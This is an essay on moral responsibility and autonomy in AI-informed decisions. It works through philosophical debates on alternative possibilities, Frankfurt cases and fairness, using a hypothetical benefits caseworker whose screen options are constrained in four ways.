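# Human autonomy and accountability when AI informs decisions

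## What it means to choose freely and to answer for a choice

An AI decision support system gives a person a score, a recommendation, a set of options or a body of evidence, and leaves the final decision to that person. A radiologist might use one to help read a scan, and a welfare office might use one to review payments. When the decision goes wrong, people want an explanation from whoever made it, and sometimes compensation or a penalty. Many think this is fair only if the decision-maker chose freely and could have done something else, a view that philosophers call the principle of alternative possibilities. Software complicates the matter because a person can make the final click even when the system has left her very little to decide.

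Much of the confusion in such cases comes from the word "responsible", which can mean that someone caused a harm, has to explain it, deserves blame for it or is legally liable for it.

### Causing, answering, being to blame

Causing an outcome is the simplest of these kinds of responsibility. It means only being part of the chain of events that led to the outcome. In *Responsibility and Autonomy*, Fischer (2010) gives the examples of lightning that starts a fire and a person whose loud sneeze wakes a baby. Being responsible in this sense shows little about whether someone deserves blame. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame for it.

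People also use "responsibilities" to mean the duties of a job, such as a head of department's duty to arrange courses or a mayor's duty to see that the city's officials are paid. Someone who neglects such duties is usually to blame, because most people take on their roles voluntarily. Fischer imagines an exception in which a dean forces an academic at gunpoint to become head of department. She now has the duties of the post, but she is presumably not to blame if she neglects them.

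In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the legal philosopher Antony Duff uses the example of a damaged car to distinguish having to explain a harm from deserving blame for it. A driver hits his neighbour's parked car. The neighbour should not blame him straight away, since it may not have been his fault, but she can expect him to explain how it happened, and can criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. He is answerable, meaning that she can rightly ask him for reasons. Those reasons may clear him of blame. If he swerved on purpose because a small boy had run into the road, he was justified. If the steering failed without warning on a car he had looked after properly, he has an excuse: hitting the neighbour's car was not the right thing to do, but he was not at fault. In both cases he accepts that he did it. He can deny even that if someone else was driving, or if an unforeseeable fit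 had left him unconscious at the wheel. He is then not answerable for the damage, because he was only a bystander or only a cause of it.

If he swerved to avoid a snail, or the steering gave way because he never had it checked, his explanation fails and the neighbour can reasonably blame him. He is then accountable, meaning open to blame, to sanction or to a duty to repair the damage. Duff calls this second stage "liability", which covers both blame in ordinary life and conviction in court. Duff holds that answerability creates a presumption of blame, which a good enough explanation defeats. An official who says "the system recommended it" has therefore given an answer, but is still open to blame unless that answer is good enough.

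Legal liability is exposure to what a court can impose, such as a conviction or an order to pay damages. It often follows moral blame, but a person can have either without the other. Someone who breaks a vase through simple carelessness is morally to blame, yet Duff points out that under English law they are guilty of criminal damage only if they broke it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Conversely, a British statute of 1964 made possession of certain drugs an offence even for a person who reasonably believed that the powder in his pocket was baking powder. Duff calls that unjust, but it was the law, so an argument that someone deserves no blame does not by itself show that a court would find them not liable.

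Philosophers use these words in different ways. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued for three distinct kinds of responsibility. On his view, an act is attributable to a person when it reflects her character, she is answerable for the judgements behind it, and she is accountable for how much regard for others it showed. Smith (2012), in a reply with the same main title, defended a single unified account. The example of the car doesn't depend on who is right, since it needs only the everyday observation that asking for reasons comes before blaming.

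Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that an AI system, at least at present, cannot itself be accountable, because it is not a moral agent and has no duties. There are standards for how such a system ought to be, but the people who design and use it have the duty to meet them. If they are right, only people can be accountable for a bad AI-informed decision, though there may be several of them and they may work for different organisations.

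### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually state two conditions for moral responsibility, each necessary and the two together sufficient. The control condition is that the person was acting freely, and the knowledge (or "epistemic") condition is that she was aware of what she was doing (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, 2018). Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds this pair at the core of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's work on punishment and traces the idea back at least to Aristotle.

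Duff illustrates the conditions of control and knowledge with a guest who knocks over a Ming vase in his host's hall. The guest is cleared if a child ran down the hall and shoved him into it, because he lacked control. He is also cleared if the host had just put the vase behind the door he was opening, because he didn't know it was there.

Control is harder to define. One standard answer is that control is the power to have done otherwise, in which case the principle of alternative possibilities just states the control condition. Others hold that control depends on how a person came to act, whatever else she could have done.

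The knowledge condition looks more straightforward, but it has troubles of its own. The Encyclopedia's example is a man named John who presses a button on a gym wall. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. There are four things that John might need to be aware of before he deserves blame:

- what he is doing (he may have taken the button for a light switch);
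- its moral significance, meaning either that it is wrong or that it has the features that make it wrong;
- its consequences, though philosophers disagree over whether he must foresee a broken arm or only that somebody might get hurt;
- that he had an alternative, such as leaving the button alone.

The condition may not require strict knowledge. The philosopher Gideon Rosen describes a would-be poisoner who buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar under that name. This time the powder really is arsenic, and the man's wife dies. He correctly believed that the powder was poison, but he had no good grounds for the belief, so he did not know it. Rosen thinks he is just as much to blame as if he had known. Some philosophers require the belief to be reasonable as well as true. On their view this poisoner would not meet the condition, though one who had never heard of the chemist's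 reputation might. Philosophers also disagree over whether the person must have the belief in mind at the time, and many accounts do not require it. For example, a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and feeds her the wrong food seems to be at fault.

Ignorance does not always excuse a person. If John threw away the operating booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that his ignorance was his own fault and does little to excuse him. Michael Zimmerman raised a well-known difficulty with this view in 1997. People cannot decide at will what to believe, so if John is to blame for his ignorance, it must be because of something he did earlier, like throwing the booklet away. But he is to blame for that only if he knew at the time that it was wrong. If he did not, we have to look for a still earlier failure, and so on until we find a moment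 when he did wrong knowingly. Such moments may be rare, and Zimmerman and others conclude that a good deal of ordinary blame is mistaken. The obvious objection is that a person could then escape blame just by never thinking about whether what she does is wrong, which is hard to accept. An official who works with AI advice may not know that a recommendation is wrong because nothing on her screen suggested it, or because she did not open the file, and only the second case resembles John's failure to read the booklet.

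Not everyone accepts the last item on the list, the need to be aware of alternatives. Neil Levy holds that a person may not need real alternatives to deserve blame, but must at least believe she has some. Carolina Sartorio disagrees and argues that someone who knows she has no other option can still be to blame, provided this knowledge plays no part in her deliberation. Their dispute is about what the person believes, and it would remain even if everyone agreed about what she was actually able to do.

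A minority of philosophers, including Alfred Mele, treat knowledge as part of control rather than as a separate condition for responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. The orthodox view keeps the two conditions apart, which is convenient for sorting cases because it distinguishes a person locked out of a screen from one misled by it.

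### Autonomy

Autonomy is self-government, which means governing one's decisions by one's own reasons and values. Accounts of autonomy generally require two things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). The person must be competent, meaning capable of rational thought and self-control, and the motives she acts on must be authentically hers, which many philosophers take to mean that she would endorse them on reflection.

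On the usual distinction, freedom concerns whether a person can act without constraint, while autonomy concerns where her motives come from. An official may have every option open to her and still have little autonomy if somebody has manipulated her into wanting the wrong one. A colleague with sound values who can't act on them because her screen is locked has autonomy but lacks freedom of action.

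The word "autonomous" can describe a whole person or a single act. Addicted smokers may run their own lives well and yet have no control over their smoking. In *The misguided marriage of responsibility and autonomy*, Oshana (2002) argues that autonomous agency and responsible agency are logically distinct, and that someone can be responsible without being an autonomous person. Oshana thinks the word's two uses have misled people into believing otherwise, because acting autonomously on one occasion is closely tied to being responsible for that act.

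Fischer holds that a person must be morally responsible in order to be autonomous, but can be responsible without being autonomous. His main evidence is weakness of will. An official might believe that she should look into a claim properly, yet approve the recommendation unread because it is nearly five o'clock. She would be acting against her own judgement, so it is doubtful that she would be governing herself, but hardly anyone would excuse her for that reason. Laitinen and Sahlgren, by contrast, treat human autonomy as essential to the concept of responsibility. Fischer seems to be right, at least about single decisions, because if every lapse from a person's own values removed her responsibility, people could be blamed for very little.

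Fischer also considers a "deferential housewife" who sincerely thinks it right to defer to her husband. She follows her own values when she defers, but those values require her to follow somebody else's lead, and Fischer is not sure whether to call that autonomy. An official who sincerely believes that she ought to follow the software is in much the same position. Kant would have been less hesitant, since he considered blind obedience to authority a failure of self-rule.

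Engineers also call a machine autonomous when it runs without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in this sense, as Laitinen and Sahlgren remark, but nobody thinks it has values. This sense is best kept out of the discussion.

### Advice and automation

In a fully automated decision, nobody decides the individual case. For example, a program computes a claimant's score and stops the payment if the score falls below a threshold. People chose the threshold and agreed to use the program, but none of them considered this claimant. With AI decision support, a person decides whether to follow the recommendation. Departing from it is called an override.

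The difference between an automated decision and a human decision informed by AI is clear in theory, but in practice it depends on what the person is able to do. If she can only confirm the system's recommendation, the process works much like an automated one, despite the human step. Some laws therefore require that the person have the power to change the outcome.

### The caseworker and the disability payment

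In a hypothetical example, a caseworker at a benefits agency is reviewing a disability payment. She may continue it, reduce it, stop it or refer the case to someone else. An AI system recommends stopping it, which is wrong because the claimant still qualifies. The payment stops, and the claimant goes without money she was entitled to. The example has four versions, which differ in the choice the caseworker had.

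1. Only "stop" can be selected. The other three options are greyed out on her screen.
2. Every option is open, but an override needs a supervisor's signature and counts against a target that she has to meet.
3. Every option is open at no cost to her, and the system shows the evidence for and against each one.
4. Every option looks open. In fact the system would silently reverse anything except "stop", so that if she chose "continue" the payment would stop all the same and she would not find out. She knows nothing of this. She considers the case, chooses "stop" for her own reasons, and the system has nothing to reverse.

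In all four versions, her click comes just before the loss, and the claimant has a letter with somebody's name on it and can ask that person why. Versions 1 and 4 have the same fixed outcome, but in version 1 she can see that it is fixed, while in version 4 she believes she is choosing among four real options. Versions 2 and 3 offer identical lists but differ in the burden of departing from the recommendation and in how much she can learn about the claim before she decides.

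Other people besides the caseworker could also be blamed. Somebody disabled the three options in version 1, and somebody set the target in version 2. In version 4, somebody built the reversal into the system and kept quiet about it, although it never had to operate. In each version, who is accountable for the lost payment: the caseworker, the people who arranged her choice, both, or nobody?

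## The argument that accountability requires alternatives

In version 1 of the disability case, the caseworker could select only "stop", so most people would hesitate to blame her. That reaction fits the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt worded the principle this way in 1969 and argued against it with cases in which a person seems blameworthy despite having had no alternative. Its defenders have mostly replied to his cases, and Capes (2024), in *The W-Defense Defended*, remarks that they have put comparatively little effort into arguing for the principle itself. One of the two main arguments for it starts from the limits of obligation, and the other starts from fairness.

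### "Ought implies can"

According to a maxim that philosophers usually trace to Kant, "ought" implies "can": a person has an obligation to do something only if she is able to do it. David Widerker used the maxim against Frankfurt in 1991. Zimmerman (1993), in *Obligation, Responsibility and Alternate Possibilities*, sets out his argument, which in simplified form runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for doing something only if she had a moral obligation not to do it.
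2. A person has a moral obligation not to do something only if it is in her power not to do it.
3. So a person is to blame for doing something only if it was in her power not to do it.

Copp (1997), in *Defending the principle of alternate possibilities*, also derives the principle from the maxim, and likewise limits it to blame.

In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, Peter van Inwagen (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about advice. Henry has promised to feed a cat, but he goes to stay with the President and the cat starves. If the cat's death is Henry's fault, he should have done something else, such as staying at home to feed it. Then if he had asked someone beforehand what to do, "You should feed the cat" would have been the right answer. But it makes no sense to advise someone to do what he can't, like telling a man with a couple of hundred dollars to take his date to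 a restaurant in France tonight. So if the death is Henry's fault, he was able to feed the cat. Similarly, a colleague who knew about the caseworker's screen in version 1 could not sensibly have told her to select "continue", and it is hard to see how anyone could say afterwards that she should have.

Zimmerman thinks that blame depends on what a person believed about her obligations and doesn't require an actual obligation. Suppose a caseworker who dislikes a claimant stops a payment that she believes the agency owes him, but he never qualified for it. Stopping it was correct, but she still seems to be to blame. This looks like a narrow exception to Widerker's argument. It matters most when someone believes she has an option that she lacks, as the caseworker does in version 4.

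Widerker later recast his argument as a challenge to anyone who blames a person without alternatives to say what that person should have done instead. Capes spells out the reasoning behind the challenge. A person is to blame only if it would have been reasonable to expect him not to act as he did, and it is not reasonable to expect this of someone who could not avoid it. In one of his examples, Sandy and George see a child drowning. Sandy can swim out to her, but George can't because he is recovering from open heart surgery. It is reasonable to expect a rescue from Sandy but not from George, and the obvious explanation is that only Sandy could carry it out. Reasonable expectations cover more than ability, since they also explain why we excuse some people who did have alternatives, such as small children and people who are ignorant through no fault of their own.

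The maxim itself is harder to defend. Widerker describes a man who borrows a rare book and promises to return it by a certain date, but a thief takes it the day before. Widerker thinks the man still ought to return the book, which would make the maxim false, although it would be unreasonable to keep expecting him to. Capes replies that the theft may end the obligation, and he concedes that the argument from reasonable expectations probably depends on the maxim. Copp defends the maxim by appealing to fairness and to the point of having moral requirements, but John Martin Fischer finds both defences flawed, according to *How To Motivate The Maxim That 'ought' Implies 'can'* (2009). The maxim's scope is also disputed. Widerker needs it to cover refraining as well as acting, but Gideon Yaffe assumed that it holds only for acts, an assumption Schnall (2001) calls unjustified in *The principle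 of alternate possibilities and 'ought' implies 'can'*.

Some critics, including Ken Levy (2005) in *Why it is Sometimes Fair to Blame Agents for Unavoidable Actions*, reject the maxim because of Frankfurt's cases. An argument that starts from the maxim will not persuade anyone who finds those cases convincing. But the maxim is very hard to deny in ordinary cases like George's.

If the argument succeeds, it shows only that the person must have been able to act otherwise at some point, not necessarily at the moment of acting. Van Inwagen draws this conclusion himself, using the example of an ambulance driver who is sent to 778 Dowling Street but drives to 78 Downing Street, and the patient dies. The driver had taken so much methamphetamine that he could not have remembered the right address, but he was still to blame because he took the drug voluntarily and knew what it did to him. Similarly,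 a caseworker who had asked the technicians to remove the other three options because they slowed her down could hardly excuse her decision later by saying she had no choice.

### Fairness

The argument from fairness starts from what blame does to the person who receives it:

1. Being morally responsible involves being open to demands and sanctions.
2. Demands and sanctions are fair only if the person had an adequate opportunity to avoid them.
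3. So a person can fairly be held morally responsible only if she had such an opportunity.

The first two steps come from the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi (2019), who sets out the argument to examine it. She adds the more troubling thought that nobody has an adequate opportunity if everything we think and do is a product of our history and environment.

David Brink and Dana Nelkin defend a version of the fairness argument using the idea of "fair opportunity" from H. L. A. Hart's work on punishment. They hold that a person is to blame only if she can recognise reasons and act on them, and has a fair opportunity to use that capacity. Brink holds that she has this opportunity if other people do not wrongfully interfere. It is not clear why the interference has to be wrongful. If a software fault had disabled the three options in version 1, the caseworker would have been just as unable to choose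 them as if a manager had disabled them. R. Jay Wallace also bases responsibility on fairness but draws a weaker conclusion. He thinks it is enough for a person to have the general power to understand moral reasons and control her conduct by them, even if she had no alternative on that occasion.

*Fairness, Sanction, and Condemnation* (Hieronymi, 2020) offers a reason why fairness would require an opportunity to avoid a sanction: a sanction deliberately burdens someone, so it needs a purpose, usually to influence how people act. For example, teachers penalise late essays to get students to submit on time. A penalty that a student could not avoid could not influence her, so it would hurt her without serving that purpose.

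Hieronymi then argues that having a choice does not guarantee that a sanction is fair, because the alternative may demand too much. A student who gets an assignment at short notice, during an important week for her family, can choose to finish it, but the late penalty may still be unfair. Hieronymi adds that a sanction can sometimes be fair even when the person had no choice. If a conscientious student oversleeps through bad luck, the teacher may still be justified in applying the penalty, because checking every such story would take too much time and invade students' privacy. Similarly, a professor who cannot help returning his library books late may fairly lose the right to borrow them.

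One could object that these penalties differ from blame. A student can lose marks for lateness without anyone thinking worse of her, but telling someone that she did wrong implies that she made a bad choice. That is much harder to justify if she had no choice. So the fairness argument seems stronger when applied to blame than to routine penalties.

The argument hardly applies to a duty to repair. Hieronymi distinguishes sanctions from burdens that fall to someone, like cleaning the kitchen after a dinner party. The agency may owe the claimant her missing money even if nobody there could have prevented the mistake.

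Fairness might require only that a person could have avoided the blame, even if they could not have avoided the act. Harrison (2004) defends a principle of this kind in *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Avoidable Blame*. He thinks it would survive even if Frankfurt's cases refuted the original principle.

### Praise without alternatives

Susan Wolf argues that blame requires that a person could have done otherwise, but praise does not. Suppose two people on different beaches each see a child struggling in the water and swim out at once because the child needs help. One could have stayed on the beach, but the other cares so much about the child that she could not have. Wolf thinks both deserve praise. Nelkin agrees that a person who does the right thing for good reasons deserves praise even if she had no alternative.

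Neither argument for the principle gives a reason to disagree. It would be odd to ask what the rescuer should have done instead, and praise isn't a burden that she needs a chance to avoid. Likewise, a caseworker who approves a payment because she sees that the claimant needs it may deserve credit even if "continue" was the only option on her screen. The objection therefore counts against the principle as a claim about all moral responsibility, but Capes and Copp defend it only for blame, which is the kind of responsibility that matters when a decision has gone wrong.

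### What "could have done otherwise" means

The words "could have" are ambiguous. In van Inwagen's example, "You could have ended my career" can mean that the listener nearly did so, by speaking carelessly at a press conference, or that he had the power to do so, because he knew about a secret bank account but kept quiet. Only power is relevant to blame, so van Inwagen prefers to say "was able to". A caseworker therefore doesn't have an alternative just because her hand might slip onto the wrong button.

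Philosophers disagree about what this power involves, largely because of determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. If determinism is true, it can seem that nobody is ever able to do anything except what they do, and the principle would then imply that nobody is ever to blame.

Classical compatibilists such as Thomas Hobbes and David Hume thought that freedom could exist in a deterministic world. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) explains that, on the conditional reading associated with them, a person could have acted differently if she would have done so given different desires or motives. This is compatible with determinism, which doesn't rule out that different desires would have led to a different action. But the condition is too easy to meet. A woman with a severe phobia of snakes might pick one up if she wanted to, but the phobia prevents her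 from wanting to, so it seems wrong to say that she could have picked it up.

On the categorical reading, the person must have been able to act otherwise with the past and the laws of nature exactly as they were. Van Inwagen argues that determinism would rule this out, since our acts would follow from the laws of nature and the distant past, and neither is up to us. On this reading, nobody could be sure that a caseworker ever had an alternative without first settling whether determinism is true.

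The more recent "new dispositionalists" treat the power to do otherwise as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. According to *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025), they hold fixed whatever underlies the person's disposition and consider a range of other circumstances in which it operates unimpaired. If she would pick up the snake in enough of them, she was able to pick it up. This improves on the conditional reading, but it needs to include opportunity as well as ability. The caseworker in version 1 knows how to continue a payment and may do it every day. When someone disables the button, she keeps that ability, as a swimmer does when she is miles from water, but she lacks the opportunity to use it.

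Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that whether a person has alternatives depends on how we describe her. We can describe her brain in minute physical detail, or describe her as an agent with beliefs and aims who is deciding what to do. Many different physical states fit the same description of her as an agent. Each physical state may lead to only one action, but different states can lead to different actions, so more than one action is possible given her state as an agent. List argues that this is the kind of possibility that matters for free will. A sceptic will say that her actual physical state still settled what she did, and that the other possibilities come from leaving out detail. List replies that law, economics and everyday psychology cannot explain what people do without treating them as choosing between options, and that this is good evidence that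 they really do choose.

List also discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Church. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took this as a free choice without an alternative. List thinks Luther did have an alternative, but could not have taken it without abandoning his values. An official who says she "could not" override the system may likewise mean that doing so would have meant abandoning her values, or she may mean that the override button did not work. Only the second gives her the excuse that she had no alternative.

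Much of this dispute does not need to be settled for AI-informed decisions. In version 1, the caseworker could not have continued the payment on any of these readings, provided the dispositional reading includes opportunity. In version 2, she could have continued it on every reading except perhaps the categorical one. On that reading, the obstacle would be determinism, which would remove everyone's alternatives regardless of the software they used.

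### Free choice and acceptable options

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz asked what options a person needs in order to live autonomously. He imagined a man trapped for life in a pit, with enough food but only trivial decisions to make, such as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. He also imagined a woman on a desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Her decisions are important, but they are all about staying alive. Both people make choices all day, yet neither has much say in how their life goes. Raz concluded that autonomy requires an adequate range of options, which must differ in more than trivial ways and must not all be about avoiding disaster.

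Raz was concerned with whole lives, and a person can live autonomously while having few options in one decision at work. His examples still show why counting options is a poor way to judge a choice. Software could let a caseworker choose the tone, layout and date of a letter that stops a payment, but not whether to stop the payment. She would have dozens of options but little more real choice than the man in the pit.

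Serena Olsaretti (1998) argues in *Freedom, Force and Choice* that a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. She criticises the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that limits on a person's options do not make her choice involuntary if other people were within their rights in setting them. In one of Olsaretti's examples, a woman is free to leave a city in the desert and wants to, but she stays because she would die on the journey, so her staying is not voluntary. Another woman lives in a city surrounded by an electric fence and stays voluntarily, because she likes it there, even though she is not free to leave.

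In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, a later reply to a critic, Olsaretti judges whether an option is acceptable by an objective standard of well-being, so merely disliking an option does not make it unacceptable. She also accepts the critic's point that a person's beliefs affect whether she acts voluntarily. Someone who stays in a room because she wrongly believes the door is locked does not stay voluntarily, even though she could walk out.

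Olsaretti treats voluntariness as necessary for holding people responsible for their choices, and she is mainly interested in whether they should bear the bad consequences. Blame for harming someone else may be different. Kant imagined a prince who threatens to hang a man unless he gives false evidence against an innocent person. The man has no alternative that is acceptable for his own well-being, but Kant insisted that he could refuse, and many people would think he should. So whether a threatened loss excuses someone must depend partly on the harm she would do by avoiding it.

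### Four tests of an effective alternative

These arguments suggest four tests for whether an option gave a person a real chance to avoid blame. An effective alternative is an option that passes all four.

1. She can select it. If "ought" implies "can", an option that she has no ability or opportunity to take is not one that she should have taken.
2. She knows of it. It is not reasonable to expect someone to use an option that she has never heard of, unless her ignorance is her own fault. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, criticises Brink's theory for neglecting a related kind of ignorance, not knowing that an act is wrong.
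3. She can take it at a bearable cost. The late essay and the desert city both involve an option that exists but costs too much.
4. It would change the outcome. Van Inwagen points out that we usually blame people for states of affairs, such as a dead cat, rather than for their actions. If the cat would have died whatever Henry did, its death was not his fault.

A pseudo-choice is a set of options that looks like a choice but contains no effective alternative. Two options that each pass only some of the tests do not together make one effective alternative. For example, a person may have only a pseudo-choice if one option is easy but useless and the other would work but mean losing her job.

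In version 1, "continue", "reduce" and "refer" all fail the first test because the caseworker cannot select them. She may still have had an effective alternative, since she could do things that were not on the screen. Perhaps she could have left the case open, with the payment continuing, while she telephoned a supervisor. If she knew she could do this and the call would have been little burden, she had an effective alternative and may be to blame for not using it. If every case closed automatically with "stop" and nobody could reverse it, she had none. Under both arguments, she would then not be to blame for the lost payment, unless she had passed up an earlier chance to prevent it. The person who disabled the options would still have to justify doing so, and probably had alternatives of their own.

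Version 2 is harder to judge. The caseworker knows about the "continue" option and can select it. Whether it would change the outcome depends on the supervisor, because an override that no supervisor ever signs would leave the claimant without her money. How much the caseworker risks depends on what happens to someone who misses the target. An awkward conversation with a manager is bearable when the claimant stands to lose the money she lives on, but the loss of the caseworker's own job might not be, particularly if referring the case to someone else would also have counted against her.

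Her reasons matter too. If she stopped the payment because she agreed with the recommendation, she did not act because of the target, so it gives her little excuse. If she thought the recommendation was wrong and followed it only to keep her job, she has a much better excuse, and more of the blame belongs to whoever set the target.

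## Cases in which a person seems responsible without alternatives

Few philosophers questioned the principle of alternative possibilities until Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that it was false. He thought it looked plausible because people had in mind cases like coercion and hypnosis, in which the same thing both makes an act unavoidable and causes the person to do it. A gunman leaves a cashier no reasonable option except to hand over the money, and he is also the reason she does it. Frankfurt looked for cases in which something makes an act unavoidable without influencing the person who does it.

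### Jones and Black

His first attempt involves a threat. A man called Jones has decided to do something, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. Jones would have given in to the threat if he had needed to, but in fact he acts only on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks he is just as responsible as he would have been without the threat. A defender of the principle can reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the story to remove that option:

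1. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act, but prefers not to interfere unless he has to.
2. Black watches for a sign of what Jones is about to decide. For example, Jones's face might always twitch before he makes one choice and never before he makes the other.
3. If Jones is about to decide against Black's wishes, Black will make him decide the other way, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain.
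4. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and does it. Black never interferes.

Jones seems fully responsible for what he did, yet he could not have done otherwise. If the principle were true, he would have an excuse:

1. A person is morally responsible for what he did only if he could have done otherwise.
2. Jones could not have done otherwise.
3. So Jones is not morally responsible for what he did.

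Black's plan makes the second step true. Since the conclusion seems false, Frankfurt rejects the first step, which is the principle itself. He argues that Jones would have done the same thing, for the same reasons, if Black had not been there. Black's plan does not explain what Jones did, so it should not affect whether we blame Jones.

Anyone who agrees must also find a fault in the arguments for the principle. To reject Widerker's argument, for instance, they must deny either that blame requires an obligation to act differently or that such an obligation requires the ability to do so.

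Frankfurt proposed instead that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise. In version 1 of the disability case, the caseworker can select only "stop". Under this principle, she still has an excuse if she thinks the claimant qualifies and clicks "stop" only because nothing else works, but a colleague with the same screen who wanted to stop the payment anyway does not.

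### Looking for an alternative

In many replies to Frankfurt, philosophers look for an alternative that Jones still had. These replies are easier to follow with John Martin Fischer's version of the story, from *Responsibility and Control* (1982). Black is now a neurosurgeon who has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any inclination to vote for the Democrat, the device will make him vote for the Republican. Jones votes Republican on his own, and the device stays idle.

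Jones could at least have felt inclined to vote for the Democrat, but that is not much of an alternative, because an inclination is hardly something a person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes a better one, which Naylor put forward in 1984. Jones could have refrained from voting Republican *on his own*, since the device would have produced his vote if he had been inclined to vote for the Democrat. Frankfurt himself had conceded that whether Jones voted Republican on his own was up to Jones.

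Fischer calls such small alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to ground responsibility. If the device had taken over, something would have happened to Jones, but he would not have done anything different. It is hard to see how the possibility of being controlled by Black could make Jones responsible when he votes freely. Some defenders of the principle answer that a flicker can matter without being a substantial act. It may show that nothing had determined Jones's vote in advance, or it may count as refraining from the choice he actually made.

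Fischer seems to be right that a flicker does not explain why Jones is responsible. His answer works less well against the principle of avoidable blame, which Michael Otsuka proposed in 1998 and Harrison later defended. Suppose Jones's vote was wrong because he had promised to vote for the Democrat. If he had started to keep his promise, the device would have forced him to break it, and nobody could have blamed him. So he could have avoided blame even though the device guaranteed his vote.

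The new dispositionalists would say that Jones keeps his abilities if the device never intervenes. But like the caseworker in version 1, he has no opportunity to use them, and defenders of the principle have traditionally held that responsibility requires both the ability and the opportunity to do otherwise.

Some cases of this kind are fairly ordinary, although other philosophers would set Frankfurt's aside as too strange and keep the principle for ordinary life. Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a learner who steers a car to the right while her instructor, who has his own controls, is ready to turn it right if she does not. Frankfurt also remarked that a machine could do Black's job, and version 4 of the disability case involves software of roughly this kind.

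### The dilemma of the prior sign

A more damaging objection, now known as the dilemma defence, concerns the sign Black uses to predict what Jones will do. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet each developed a version of it. Suppose that just before Jones votes, the device detects a sign that he will vote Republican, so it stays idle. Either the sign guarantees that he will vote that way or it does not.

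If the sign settles the vote, something determined Jones's choice before he made it. Many defenders of the principle are libertarians about free will, who think that nobody is responsible for a choice that earlier causes determined, so they will not agree that Jones is responsible. Frankfurt cannot simply insist that he is, because that would assume what the case is meant to prove. If the sign does not settle the vote, Jones could still have voted for the Democrat after showing it, which is a real alternative and much more substantial than a flicker.

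In reply, Fischer accepts, for the sake of argument, that the sign settles the vote. He now claims only that if Jones is not responsible, the device cannot be the reason, because it had no effect on him. This would show that losing one's alternatives does not in itself remove responsibility. But whatever determined the vote also took away Jones's alternatives, and it did affect him, so libertarians have some reason to be unconvinced.

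In 1998, Alfred Mele and David Robb tried to construct a case that doesn't rely on a sign. Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will make him decide to vote Republican at a particular moment, unless he makes that decision on his own at that very moment. The process does not interfere with Jones's thinking, and he does decide on his own. But to rule out a decision for the Democrat at that moment, the process must also disable whatever in his brain would have produced it. Critics doubt that blocking every decision but one differs from determining the decision.

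Derk Pereboom's tax evasion case also uses a sign, but makes it something the person would need in order to choose otherwise. Joe is considering whether to claim an illegal tax deduction. He is inclined to claim it, and only a forceful moral reason could change his mind, though even that might not be enough. If such a reason occurred to him, a device implanted by a neuroscientist would detect this sign and make him choose to evade the tax. None occurs to him, so he claims the deduction without the device intervening.

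Nothing determined Joe's choice, since a moral reason could have occurred to him at any moment before it. But he could not have chosen to pay, because he would first have needed a moral reason, and the device would then have taken over. A defender of the principle might say that Joe could have thought harder about whether evasion was wrong, and that we blame him for not doing so. This alternative is more than a flicker, since thinking is something Joe does. Still, he seems blameworthy for evading the tax as well as for not thinking about it, so Pereboom's case looks like the best of these attempts.

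### What remains disputed

Philosophers disagree about whether any of these cases succeeds. Storrs-Fox (2025), in *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP*, leaves that question open and examines the everyday excuses that seem to support the principle. In one example, someone secretly drugs Krishani's coffee. The drug slows her reactions so much that she cannot avoid hitting a pedestrian who runs in front of her car, and she does not seem blameworthy. In a second example, the drug is weaker. Krishani is able to brake in time, but there is a small risk that the drug will delay her, and it does. She could have avoided the pedestrian, yet she still does not seem blameworthy.

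Krishani seems to be excused in both examples because the drug caused the collision. That fits Frankfurt's view that an obstacle excuses someone only if it explains what they did. Storrs-Fox claims only to have removed some of the principle's support, not to have refuted it. Some philosophers deny the argument's assumption that a person can be fully able to do something on a particular occasion and still fail, as when a good golfer misses an easy putt.

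A person's view of determinism does not settle their view of these cases. Kadri Vihvelin, a compatibilist, argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that anyone persuaded by Frankfurt's stories has accepted a bad argument. Fischer argued in *Responsibility and Control* that an incompatibilist, who thinks determinism rules out responsibility, can accept what Frankfurt says about Jones. Black's device plays no part in what Jones does, whereas if determinism is true, earlier causes produce everything we do.

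### Failing to act

Frankfurt's stories are about actions, and responsibility for failing to act seems to work differently. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from van Inwagen, Bob sees robbers beating a man outside his house. He considers calling the police but decides it is not worth the trouble. He does not know that every telephone in the city is dead. We can blame Bob for not trying to call the police, but he does not seem responsible for failing to call them, because he could not have done so.

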